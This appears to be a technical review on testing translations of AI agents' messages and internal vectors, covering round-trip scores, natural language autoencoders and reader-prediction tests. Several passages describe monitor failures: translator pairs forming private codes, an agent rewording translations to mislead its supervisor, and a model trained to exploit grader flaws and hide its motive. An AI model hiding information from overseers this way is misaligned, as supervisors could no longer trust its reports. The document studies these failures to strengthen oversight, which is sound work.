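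Scores tend to be lower for languages with little outside text. In M-GATE, a language's average score rose with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, with a correlation of 0.86. German scored 0.88 out of 1 and Fijian 0.29. An agent code has even less outside text than Fijian, so a language model without special training should score lower still. Training the two translators together can hide this failure by teaching them a private convention that raises the score while the English is still wrong.

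The human-language studies rank models by averages over many texts, but a supervisor of agents often needs to know whether one particular sentence is translated correctly. Somers made the same distinction in 2005. Neither of the 2026 studies checks individual translations against the judgment of someone who can read the intermediate text.

### Finding out which leg failed

When a message comes back changed, either the translator or the back-translator may have made the mistake. You can find out which by replacing one and keeping the other. Aiken and Park replaced the translator, comparing Korean versions produced by a person and by a program that were both back-translated the same way.

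People can't translate an agent code themselves, but they can describe what the sender saw, and these descriptions can be used to check the back-translator. If the back-translator produces the right code from 95 percent of the descriptions but only 60 percent of the translator's sentences, the translator is probably the source of the errors. If it manages 60 percent in both cases, it is too weak for the test to reveal much about the translator. The descriptions should cover the same situations as the translations, because a back-translator may handle common codes well and rare ones badly.

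Running both kinds of back-translator helps to narrow down the fault.

| Trained-together score | Independent score | Independent score on people's descriptions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The translation keeps the content, in ordinary words |
| High | Low | High | The translator uses words in a private sense, like C |
| Low | Low | High | The translator leaves something out, like B |
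| High | Low | Low | The independent back-translator is too weak to judge |

D falls between the second and third rows. Its sentences are enough for its own partner, but anyone else is missing the crate.

### Omissions and inventions

The round-trip test is best at detecting omissions. B translates the codes K1 and K2 into the same sentence, so no back-translator can tell from that sentence which code it came from, and B scores 50 percent. Even a back-translator that trained with B cannot do better if it sees only the sentence.

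The limit rises when one code is much more common than the other. If nine crates in ten are sturdy, a back-translator that always assumes a sturdy crate scores 90 percent on B's sentences, even though it gets every message about a fragile crate wrong. Omitting rare facts barely lowers the score, just as dropping exceptions barely lowers it in a substitution test. Reporting the rare cases separately solves the problem in both tests.

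Omissions remain common even with strong models. While looking for harder sentences, Burkert and colleagues tried 133 candidates with seven languages. Numbers, dates and idioms mostly survived. The translations most consistently lost who did what, particularly where a passage had two people of the same gender and only the context showed which one a pronoun meant. In their example, "she dismissed his concerns" comes back as "the concerns were dismissed". A supervisor reading a log of agent messages with that fault would learn that somebody had deleted a file but not which agent did.

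Back-translation can fail to penalize invented details. Suppose translator A added "and the floor is wet" to each of its sentences. The code cannot express the state of the floor, so an independent back-translator would ignore the addition and return the right code, and A would score 100 percent. D scores 50 percent because it leaves out the crate. Its invented claim about the floor does not lower its score, so D and B get the same score although only D makes a false claim.

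The test also passes a translation that is more specific than the message, such as "hexagon" for "many" in the shapes game. Translating "hexagon" back into the less expressive language gives "many" again, so the round trip is perfect. Burkert and colleagues excluded deliberately ambiguous sentences from M-GATE because a round trip forces the model to choose one meaning. A tester of agent codes can't exclude vague messages without already knowing which ones are vague.

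An independent back-translator catches a false statement that contradicts the code, as with C. To look for unsupported additions, the tester can delete one claim at a time from the translation and translate it back. If the returned code doesn't change, the round trip provides no evidence for that claim. Some true claims will also fail this check because the rest of the sentence implies them, so the check only identifies claims to examine in another way.

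### When two codes mean the same thing

A faithful translation can also fail this test. Suppose the scout has a fifth code, K5, and uses K1 and K5 equally often to mean that the north dock is free and the crate is fragile. A correctly translates both as "North dock is free, crate is fragile". The back-translator has to pick one code, so half of these messages come back as the other one. If the four situations are equally common, A's score drops from 100 to 87.5 percent, although its translations are as accurate as before.

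A translator could avoid the loss by wording the two codes differently, for example by writing "the crate is fragile" for K1 and "the crate is breakable" for K5. A back-translator trained with it would soon learn the difference, and the score would return to 100 percent. The reader would gain nothing and might wonder how a fragile crate differs from a breakable one. Exact match therefore rewards a translator for inventing distinctions, at least when the back-translator is trained with it.

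Vectors have the same problem on a larger scale. Two vectors can be far apart and still have the same effect on the receiver, so a translation can keep everything the receiver uses and get a low FVE.

Comparing the receiver's behaviour after the original and the returned message removes most of these false alarms. If the loader does the same thing after K1 and K5, returning one for the other does not affect the loader. Before merging the two codes, though, the tester should check whether anything in the sender's situation predicts which one it sends. If the scout uses K5 only when the crate is also leaking, and the loader ignores leaks, the codes are interchangeable for the loader but not for a supervisor. A translation that gives both codes the same sentence leaves out the leak.

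## What a high round-trip score leaves open

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, published in May 2026, are the best-studied translators trained on their own round-trip score. They also produced the descriptions of internal vectors used in the rabbit and reward edits.

These are a model's internal vectors rather than messages between agents, but agents can send each other vectors of the same kind, as the planner of Du and colleagues did. A translator for those messages would also have no correct translations to learn from, so the round-trip score would be the obvious training objective. Internal vectors are also convenient to study because researchers have the text the model was reading and can check many of the translator's claims against it.

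### How the training works

The system uses three copies of the model under study. One copy stays unchanged and supplies the vectors. Another becomes the translator, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and has a slot where the vector goes in. The remaining copy becomes the back-translator, or reconstructor, which reads the description and outputs a vector. Training has four steps:

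1. Cut a large number of texts off at random points and record the model's vector at the last word of each.
2. Give each cut-off text to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask which four or five features a language model would rely on to predict what comes next. Claude never sees the vector.
3. Teach the translator to write Claude's summary when given the vector, and the back-translator to produce the vector when given the summary. The round trip then typically has an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
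4. Drop the summaries. Have the translator describe new vectors in its own words and the back-translator rebuild them. The reward for a description is minus the squared distance between the rebuilt vector and the original, and the translator becomes more likely to write descriptions like those that scored well. The back-translator learns from the same descriptions at the same time.

The translators for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Outsiders can reproduce scores in this range. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a LessWrong post, reports 0.712 for Anthropic's public translators on texts kept out of training.

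The reward depends only on the distance between two vectors. The English affects it only as input to the back-translator, so nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that when they skipped the summaries in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. Only the summaries tie the words to their ordinary meanings. A penalty in step 4 for drifting too far from the starting point helps keep the text readable.

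The objective also ignores a vector's length, because the system first scales every vector to the same length. That may do little harm inside a language model, but an agent could, for example, signal urgency by sending a longer vector, and a translator trained this way would never learn to mention the urgency.

### Useful descriptions full of false claims

For most vectors, nobody knows what a correct description would contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore built five tests around information they could expect a vector to hold, such as a user's occupation when the conversation reveals it. A grader tried to recover that information from the description. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 translator's rise from 83 to 86 percent on one set of classification questions. The researchers note that a language model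 given the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can therefore show that one translator is better than another, but not that a translator reveals anything the text doesn't.

A harder test used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the model that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent had to find this hidden motive. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of runs with the translator and in under 3 percent without it, even when it had other tools for looking inside the model. It could not search the training data in either case. This is decent evidence that the descriptions contain something useful. However, the translator started out as a copy of the model under audit, so the information about the motive may have come from the translator's own weights instead of the vector.

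The same descriptions contain many false claims. One translation mentioned a chronicle called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, but the text, which was about Korean historical records, never named it. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and false claims were usually related to the text. Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. This repetition is useful evidence, but weaker than agreement among independent sources, because the same translator wrote all the descriptions and can make the same mistake each time.

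The share of false claims stayed roughly flat as the Claude translators trained. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the translators that Anthropic released for four open models. A separate language model (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) answered questions about each text from the description alone, and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. It also split each description into claims and checked them against the text.

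| Model | Questions answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Readers of the Qwen descriptions could almost always pick the right continuation, although more than nine in ten of the descriptions' claims had no support in the source text. One source text identified Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, and a description of it gave three different real names, all wrong. The description still conveyed that the text was about somebody's real name, which is probably all a reader needs to choose among ten continuations.

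Lek and colleagues also trained their own translators for three models. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose along with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Any two quantities that rise over a training run will correlate, whatever the reason, and they leave open whether these two have to rise together. Still, neither their runs nor Anthropic's give any sign that training on the round-trip score reduces false claims.

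They also point out that the reward can miss true information. Suppose a unit vector is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The sentence "it points east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but it earns no reward, because the back-translator has to answer with a single direction and its average squared error is 2 with or without the sentence. If it guesses east, for example, the error is 0 or 4 with the sentence, and 0, 2, 2 or 4 without it.

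Lek and colleagues replaced the reward with one that does credit such sentences. The share of unsupported claims fell from 84 to 72 percent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 percent for Gemma, and from 81 to 73 percent for the third model, Apertus. Readers could extract about as much information as before. However, most claims were still unsupported.

### Rewording the description

A translator and back-translator that train together could hide information in the form of the text, such as the order of the sentences or the choice between two synonyms. The back-translator would rely on this information, but a person reading the text wouldn't notice it.

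To test for hidden signals, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions without changing their meaning and scored them again. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating the text into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims and compressing the text to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, but both remove content, so the researchers didn't count this as a sign of hidden signals.

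A round-trip score that stays high after the translation is paraphrased is good evidence against signals in the form of the text, and the check takes little enough effort that anyone who trains translators on a round-trip score should run it. But it can't detect words used in a private sense. Translator C's sentence for K1 might be paraphrased as "The southern dock is available and the crate is robust", and a back-translator trained with C would probably still return K1, because the paraphrase keeps the original's error.

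In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an uninvolved model rewrite descriptions from one of the released translators. This moved the rebuilt vector only 2.1 percent of the way towards the vector of another conversation. Denamganaï concludes that the pair had developed no private conventions. The result supports this for conventions of wording, but the check would not detect a convention like C's.

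### A translator that started from false descriptions

The summaries in step 2 give the words their ordinary meanings. To test what happens when the summaries are wrong, two researchers used Anthropic's code to train translators for Qwen2.5-7B and changed what Claude wrote in the summaries. They posted this follow-up on the Alignment Forum in July 2026.

The researchers began with summaries that were merely odd. In one run, every summary ended by declaring that Carthage must be destroyed, and the translator dropped the sentence within the first 100 of 780 rounds of step 4. In another run, Claude wove a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, and after 200 rounds only 0.6 percent of descriptions mentioned the city. The researchers attribute this to the length limit on descriptions, since words that don't help rebuild the vector take up room that other words could use. The reward therefore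 removes some kinds of nonsense.

For the main experiment, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. To judge the results, they had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim against its text. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, a stricter standard than sounding sensible.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
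|---|---|---|
| Back-translator's FVE on Claude's summaries, after step 3 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Round-trip FVE, after step 4 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text, after step 3 | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text, after step 4 | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3 percent of its claims were false, the translator that started from false summaries finished only 0.02 behind the ordinary translator on the round-trip score. Someone who saw only the two scores could not tell which translator had learned from false summaries. Even the ordinary translator's share of true claims fell by almost two thirds during step 4.

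The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true details produce the score, and most of the false claims add nothing to it. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which covers the last word, matters far more to the score than the others. The researchers then trained a translator on final paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after only 540 rounds.

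The other explanation is that the false claims carry information. They may share a vague theme with the text, or follow a pattern that the back-translator can learn but a person can't see. The researchers compare this to *subliminal learning*, in which a model trained on numbers that its teacher produced picks up the teacher's preference for some animal. If so, the false claims work like translator C's sentences, and the description is a code written in English words.

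The result for final paragraphs supports the explanation that a few true details produce the high score. The researchers didn't directly test whether the descriptions carry a hidden code. Both explanations could be partly right. One could separate them by reversing each false claim in the descriptions and scoring the text again. The score would change if the false claims were part of a code, but not if they were padding.

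An experiment described in the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post trained a translator to quote the last 64 word-pieces of the text instead of describing it. It also scored 0.67. Given a text about paleo recipes, the translator wrote a different passage about paleo recipes, with the right last word but invented content. The experimenter did this quickly and doesn't put much weight on it, but it is a third style of text with practically the same score.

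These results may not generalise far, because the researchers trained on one small, fairly old model and used 20,000 documents where Anthropic used 100,000. The percentages also depend on the judgement of a language model that was told to be lenient with partial credit. The researchers point out that Anthropic's translator for Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often. Its claims were true 64 percent of the time for a text's theme, 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for details. Yet its FVE was 0.61, below the 0.70 of the researchers' own ordinary translator. The two teams used different judges and models, so the comparison is rough, but the translator with the higher FVE did not make more true claims.

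### Good enough to identify, too vague to trust

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at nearly the same method and found a similar mixture of success and error. The starting point was different: Chalnev first trained a translator for Qwen3-8B to answer questions about vectors and guess the surrounding words. When its descriptions were translated back into vectors, the closest match among 1,000 candidates was the original vector in 95.7 percent of cases. But the translator described a text about Alice giving apples to Bob as one about Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev says the retrieval result mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good.

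The arithmetic test shows how much a translation can leave out. Chalnev gave the model unfinished sums such as "4 * 7 =" and translated the vector at the end. For problems with two-digit answers, none of the 50 descriptions contained the right answer, and only 52 percent contained its first digit. A *linear probe*, a simple formula fitted to read one particular fact from a vector, got the first digit right every time, so the translation was leaving out information that the vector contained. This kind of error is worrying for agents that pass each other numbers, such as a price or a dosage, because the description would still be right that the message contains a number.

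Translations can also contain conclusions that the vector lacks. If the translator guesses the arithmetic problem from the vector, it can solve the problem itself and report the answer. A reader would then believe that the sender had already solved it.

Denamganaï tested whether descriptions that identify a vector also describe it truthfully. In all 320 comparisons, the back-translator preferred a vector's own description to one from another conversation. But when the alternative was a copy of the description with one claim made false, it preferred the original only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 comparisons, the 95 percent interval runs from about 47 to 73 percent, so this may be no better than chance. Denamganaï attributes the result to training, which doesn't require a description to rule anything out.

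The experiment treats the translator's own description as true, but such descriptions are often wrong in the details. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50 percent. The figure is a better measure of how little single claims affect the back-translator than of how often it detects a false one. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a vector and still be wrong about what the vector does.

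### Checking claims one at a time

An alternative to scoring a whole description is to check each claim in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the back-translator, deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the rebuilt vector became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were so noisy that the researchers consider the back-translator only a weak check on any single claim.

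In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen translator by replacing each with a false alternative instead of deleting it. Only 2.1 percent of the changes lowered the score noticeably. The method misses some claims that do matter, as it recovered a topic known to be in the vector just 28 percent of the time. Dividing 2.1 by 0.28 gives a very rough corrected figure of 7.5 percent, which is still low. Paraphrasing the translations left the score intact, while masking their content words destroyed it, so the score seems to depend on the gist.

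Dingeto also built artificial texts from templates, so the true content of every vector was known. In all five runs with standard training, the translator and back-translator developed what Dingeto calls private codes, false wording that the score depended on. Reversing the false claims lowered the score in 53 to 89 percent of cases with the back-translator trained alongside the translator, but in only 8 to 23 percent with an independent one. True claims still affected the score with both, so the independent back-translator wasn't simply worse at its job. These systems are small and artificial, but they show that ordinary training can produce a translator like C without anyone intending it.

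A tester of agent messages can do both checks, first looking up whether each claim is true and then reversing the claim to see whether the score falls.

| | Reversing the claim lowers the score | Reversing the claim changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | The back-translator uses this fact | The fact has no effect on the score, or the rest of the text implies it |
| **The claim is false** | The words have a private sense, like C's "south", or the claim is a near miss | The translator made it up at no cost, like a wet floor added to A's sentences |

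A near miss is a false claim, such as one naming the wrong Korean chronicle, from which the back-translator can still infer that the text concerns Korean history. An independent back-translator helps to separate near misses from private senses. The chronicle's name should also help an independent back-translator, because it has its ordinary meaning, whereas C's "south" would mislead one.

To check whether a claim is true, the tester needs a record of what the sender saw. Lek and colleagues required their judge to quote the passage that supports or contradicts each claim, which makes its verdicts easy to audit. The tester should report themes, names and details separately, since a translator that is right about most themes may still get most names wrong. A tester who controls the sender's input can also plant a few specific facts, such as an invented order number, and check whether they appear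 in the translation.

Some claims in a description, such as that the scout is hiding something, can't be checked against the scout's input. Anthropic gives the same warning about claims concerning a model's reasoning, so it reads the descriptions for themes and looks for independent confirmation before relying on them. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with answers in the original language. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable*, another LessWrong post, approves of using descriptions to suggest ideas that are then checked, but complains that Anthropic's video about the method mentioned no limitations.

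### Keeping the training score out of the evidence

A high round-trip score shows that a description contains enough information for one particular back-translator to rebuild most of the vector. If the translator was trained on that score, the score shows little else, because training favors any text that raises it. In the false-start experiment, training raised the score with text that contained almost no true claims. A low score means that even the back-translator paired with the translator couldn't recover the message. A tester can therefore use the training score to reject a translator but not to approve one.

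The score is also easy to manipulate. Dingeto simulated an adversary that replaced a true word in a description with a false one, choosing whichever replacement scored best. This removed about 87 percent of the penalty the false word would otherwise have received. An agent could mislead its supervisor this way if it helped write the translations and could see their scores.

Training on a better check instead doesn't solve the problem. Dingeto tried rewarding the translator for claims that the score depends on. The reward went up, but a separate audit of the claims found no improvement, because the translator had only restructured its sentences in a way that raised the reward. At least one check has to stay out of both training and the choice between candidate translators, since picking the best of fifty by some score is a mild form of training on it.

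A system's designers can also train the sender so that chosen facts are easy to read from its vectors. Dingeto did this with a small language model, Pythia-160M, and then fitted new probes for those facts. The probes ranked a true claim above a false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the same model without the extra training, and any loss of language ability was too small to measure reliably. The method covers only facts listed in advance. In the warehouse example, those would be the dock and the crate, which a supervisor could check directly against the vector without trusting the translator's sentence.

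## Asking readers to predict what the agents will do

For facts outside such a list, the supervisor still depends on the translator's sentences. People read those sentences to learn what the agents know and what they will do next, and a reader-prediction test measures whether the sentences help them do so.

The test is good at exposing errors like translator C's, because a person who reads "South dock is free" will expect the loader at the south dock.

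### Running the test

1. Pick situations that nobody used to build the translator. Record what the sender saw and what the receiver did in each one.
2. Write questions that this record can settle, before anyone has read a translation.
3. Translate the messages, letting the translator see only what existed before the receiver acted.
4. Show readers whatever a supervisor would normally have in front of them, plus the translation. They answer every question and rate their confidence.
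5. Score the answers against the record.
6. Put the same questions to readers who have no translation, and to readers who have the true facts.

The restriction in step 3 keeps the translator from leaking the agents' actions to readers. A translator that has watched the loader drive to the north dock can write "North dock is free" without decoding anything, and its readers will correctly predict where the loader goes. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) describe a similar problem with explanations of classifier predictions. Some explanations contain the model's predicted probability, so anyone who reads one knows the output. Three earlier studies had tested people on the same examples that the explanations covered.

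Hase and Bansal also made people answer every question. If readers can skip questions, a translation that is clear about a few easy cases and useless elsewhere will score well on the ones they answer. Confidence ratings recover some of the information lost by forcing an answer, such as whether the reader was guessing. A reader of B's "North dock is free" knows they are guessing about the crate, while a reader of C's sentence is confident in a wrong answer.

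### What to ask

Under the belief standard, a tester can ask the reader what the sender saw and check the answer against the sender's input. In the warehouse example, the reader says which dock is free and whether the crate is fragile.

A tester can also ask readers to predict what the receiver will do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls the equivalent task for a single model *forward simulation*. People get an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

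The hardest question is what the receiver would do if one fact were different. Doshi-Velez and Kim called this kind of task *counterfactual simulation*. In their version, people work out what would have to change for the model to give some other output. Hase and Bansal instead showed people an edited input and asked them to predict the output, which is easier to do with many readers.

A question of this kind can catch translator D on speed alone, where the substitution test missed it. A reader of D's translation of K1 believes that the floor is wet. When the tester asks whether the loader would have driven faster with a sturdy crate, the reader says no, because the floor would still be wet. The tester then shows the scout a sturdy crate at the north dock, the scout sends K2, and the loader drives fast.

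This test is simple when the receiver picks a dock, but many agents write text or code, which no reader could predict word for word. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, point out that an explanation can still be useful if it narrows the possibilities, for example from all summaries of an article to those that mention the opening ceremony. The tester can ask readers to predict a property of an agent's output, such as whether it will delete any files. The tester can also mix the real output with invented ones and have readers pick it out, but the invented ones must be written carefully because readers may spot them by their style.

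### A faithful translation can still fail

What a receiver does depends on the message, what else it can see, and its own habits, but a translation covers only the message. Suppose A accurately translates K1 as "North dock is free, crate is fragile", and the reader doesn't know that the loader slows down for fragile crates. The reader gets the dock right but has to guess the speed, so A scores 50 percent on dock and speed together. B leaves out the crate and would also score 50 percent, so the test would not show that A's translation is more accurate.

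One remedy is to teach readers the receiver's habits with practice examples. Hase and Bansal gave people 16 examples of a model's predictions before testing them. Participants couldn't look back at the examples, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned, so people testing agents should probably keep the examples in view.

The practice examples must not contain the translator's own sentences, because readers would then learn C's private language, as a back-translator does when it trains with C. Examples written from the sender's record ("The crate was fragile, and the loader drove slowly") teach readers the loader's habits without teaching them that language.

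The other remedy is to ask readers only about the sender's situation, because the receiver's habits don't affect those answers. This is often the better choice for a supervisor, and it also works when the receiver ignored the message.

The table gives the warehouse scores for readers who know how the loader responds to English. These readers see no connection between the floor and the crate.

| Translator | Dock and speed | Shelf, later | What the scout saw (dock and crate) |
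|---|---|---|---|
| A (accurate) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B (omits the crate) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C (states the opposite) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| D (invents the floor) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% |

D gets full marks on dock and speed for the same reason as in the substitution test, and it ties with B on what the scout saw because no question mentions the floor. C scores below chance throughout. When this happens in real data, readers have probably learned something from the translation and got it backwards.

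### What to compare the readers with

Readers often do well without any message, because the situation makes the next step obvious. Suppose readers who see only the context answer 48 percent of the questions correctly. Readers who also get the translation answer 62 percent, and readers who get the context and the true facts answer 80 percent. The facts are worth 32 points, and the translation supplies 14 of them:

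$$\frac{62-48}{80-48} = \frac{14}{32} \approx 44\%$$

The test needs a lot of answers. Even with 400 in each group, the sampling error on that 44 percent is about 18 points either way, so the true figure could easily be 30 or 60 percent.

The facts group also shows how much readers' predictions suffer from not knowing the receiver. If people who have all the facts still get only 55 percent right, readers don't know the receiver well enough for the test to reveal much about any translator. The 80 percent is not a strict maximum, though, because readers of a faithful translation could beat readers of the facts. For example, if both docks are free and the scout simply picks one, the message determines where the loader goes, but the facts don't.

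Instead of comparing separate groups, a test can have the same people answer twice, first without the translation and then with it. Hase and Bansal used this design, and so does *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) for explanations of a model's answers. The design cancels out differences between readers, but people may do better the second time because it is their second attempt. Giving some of them the translation of an unrelated message in the second round would measure this effect.

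The situations should also include plenty in which the receiver did not take the sensible action. Otherwise, a reader can score well by predicting the sensible action every time. Hase and Bansal made sure that the model was wrong as often as it was right, so nobody could do well by giving the correct answer and assuming the model would agree. They also made sure that half of their edited inputs did not change the model's prediction.

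### State guessing in *Translating Neuralese*

Andreas and colleagues ran an early version of this test on their agents' vectors in 2017. A reader got one translated message and two possible situations, and had to say which situation the sender had been in. Besides the driving game, they used two picture games. In one, the sender had to identify one of two colours, and in the other, one of two photographs of birds.

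Most of the readers were simulated. The researchers trained a simple model on records of people playing the games to score how well a phrase fitted a situation, based on the words in the phrase. The table shows how often this simulated reader picked the right situation.

| Game | Random translation | Most likely phrase | Belief matching | People's own messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 50% | 72% | 86% | 83% |
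| Birds | 50% | 57% | 75% | 77% |
| Driving | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% |

For colours, the reader did slightly better with translated vectors than with people's messages. The researchers conclude that the agents had found a better strategy than the people in their data, and that translation preserved it. In the driving game, belief matching scored 7 points above random translation, while people's own messages scored 27 points above it. A supervisor who relied on the belief-matching translations would be wrong in more than two cases in five.

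In the opposite direction, an agent given people's phrases translated into vectors picked the right driving situation 61 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for vectors produced by agents. Belief matching beat the other two methods in all three games and both directions, which is fairly good evidence that it is the best of the three. It is less clear whether it is good enough for the driving game.

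Choosing between two situations is also an easy test. In the warehouse, B's "North dock is free" rules out both situations with a free south dock, so readers have to guess only when the alternative is the other situation with a free north dock. If the tester picks the alternative at random, B's readers are right 83 percent of the time, although B leaves out half of what the scout saw. If the tester always picked the most confusable alternative, they would be right 50 percent of the time.

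Andreas and colleagues defend the simulated reader by reporting that it matched people's judgments 83 percent of the time for colours, 77 percent for birds and 77 percent for driving. Its scores on people's own messages, in the last column of the table, are the same, so both sets of figures may be a single measurement of how often the simulated reader picked the situation a person was describing. If so, they don't show how well it predicts the guesses of a human reader, who might do better or make different mistakes. A reader that looks only at which words occur also can't tell "north is free and south is blocked" from "south is free and north is blocked".

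### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Researchers have studied explanations of a model's decisions much more than translations of agent messages. The questions are similar, because in both cases people read a text about a system they can't inspect and then try to predict what it will do. The results on explanations are a reason not to expect too much.

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 answers from 32 students, who predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews or people's incomes. They tested five kinds of explanation. LIME, which lists the features that pushed the model towards its answer, raised the students' accuracy on the income data by about 11 points. Showing the most similar known example raised their accuracy on edited inputs by about 10 points. No other comparison showed a clear effect. The researchers made twenty such comparisons on overlapping slices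 of the data, and about one in twenty would look significant by chance, so even the two positive results are somewhat uncertain.

One of their failures shows how an explanation can be right and still not help people predict what a model will do. A model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review began "A teary film", and the explanation gave no basis for predicting the model's answer to a review without the word "bittersweet". Across all the methods, 7 of 13 people predicted the new answer correctly. A translation of one message has the same limit, because it conveys what the sender reported and may not show how the agents would react to something else.

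*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to explanations that language models write about their own answers. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered the opposite. On yes-or-no questions, the models' answers matched what readers had inferred from the explanations about 80 percent of the time.

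That 80 percent has no baseline, because Chen and colleagues didn't ask readers to predict without the explanation. They also counted only follow-up questions that the explanation seemed to settle. When they made the model justify the answer it had rejected, the score fell from 83 to 38 percent, so their test does pick up bad explanations. Testers of translations could copy this control by including a translation with its facts deliberately reversed and checking that readers predict badly from it.

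Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing baseline in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* by having 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could well be chance. On questions that changed an assumption behind the original question, they were right 36 percent of the time before the explanation and 40 percent after, both worse than a coin toss.

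### Language models as stand-in readers

People are slow and expensive, so testers will want to use a language model as the reader. Chen and colleagues tested whether a model could replace people by measuring agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the yes-or-no questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 among people. On a second task, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27. The older GPT-3.5 did much worse, with 0.34 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.06 on the second task. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, although people agreed little on the second task.

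Hong and Roth got a less encouraging result. Their model matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60 percent of the time, when chance agreement would be 50 percent. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from their instructions. Chen and colleagues asked people to judge whether the explanation logically implied an answer, while Hong and Roth asked them to guess what a "robot" would say.

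The more serious discrepancy is in how much the explanations seemed to help. They raised the accuracy of Hong and Roth's weaker model reader by about 30 points on average, that of the stronger one by about 15, and that of people by 2. The comparison is rough, because the model readers worked on more questions and on explanations from three models. The model readers could apparently also decline to answer, since the weaker one scored only 40.5 percent without explanations on one set of yes-or-no questions. Part of their gain may therefore be a greater willingness to guess. Even so, a tester who used only the model readers would have thought the explanations far more useful than people found them.

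A stand-in for human readers needs to be checked on how much the translations improve its predictions, since that is what the test reports. The tester can ask real people a few hundred questions, with and without translations, and see whether their predictions improve by about the same amount. Agreement on individual answers is not enough, because most of it may come from questions that can be answered from the context alone.

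A model standing in for a human reader can also fail by being too capable. A strong model may work out from context what a busy supervisor would miss, which makes the translation look unnecessary. It may also pick up a regularity in the translator's wording that no person would notice, which makes the translation look clearer than it is.

### Whether the description adds anything to the input

It has been hard to improve on context alone with descriptions of a model's internal vectors. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools for reading vectors, including the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Three of the four researchers had also worked on those autoencoders, so they had no obvious motive to make the autoencoders look bad.

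The researchers began by collecting examples of odd behaviour in open models. For example, when Gemma-3-27B explained a function with parameters named "max" and "min", it got the range of the function's results wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made that mistake in 1 of 30. They turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour". A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points.

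A strong language model then judged each claim. It saw the whole conversation, and in some conditions it could also consult one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its judgments compared with seeing the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it still held after another model searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

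The tools changed the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better, but misleading output cancelled out the gains. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour. However, they stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the claims in which the feature caused the behaviour. The predictor had to guess the link, which it could do from the conversation.

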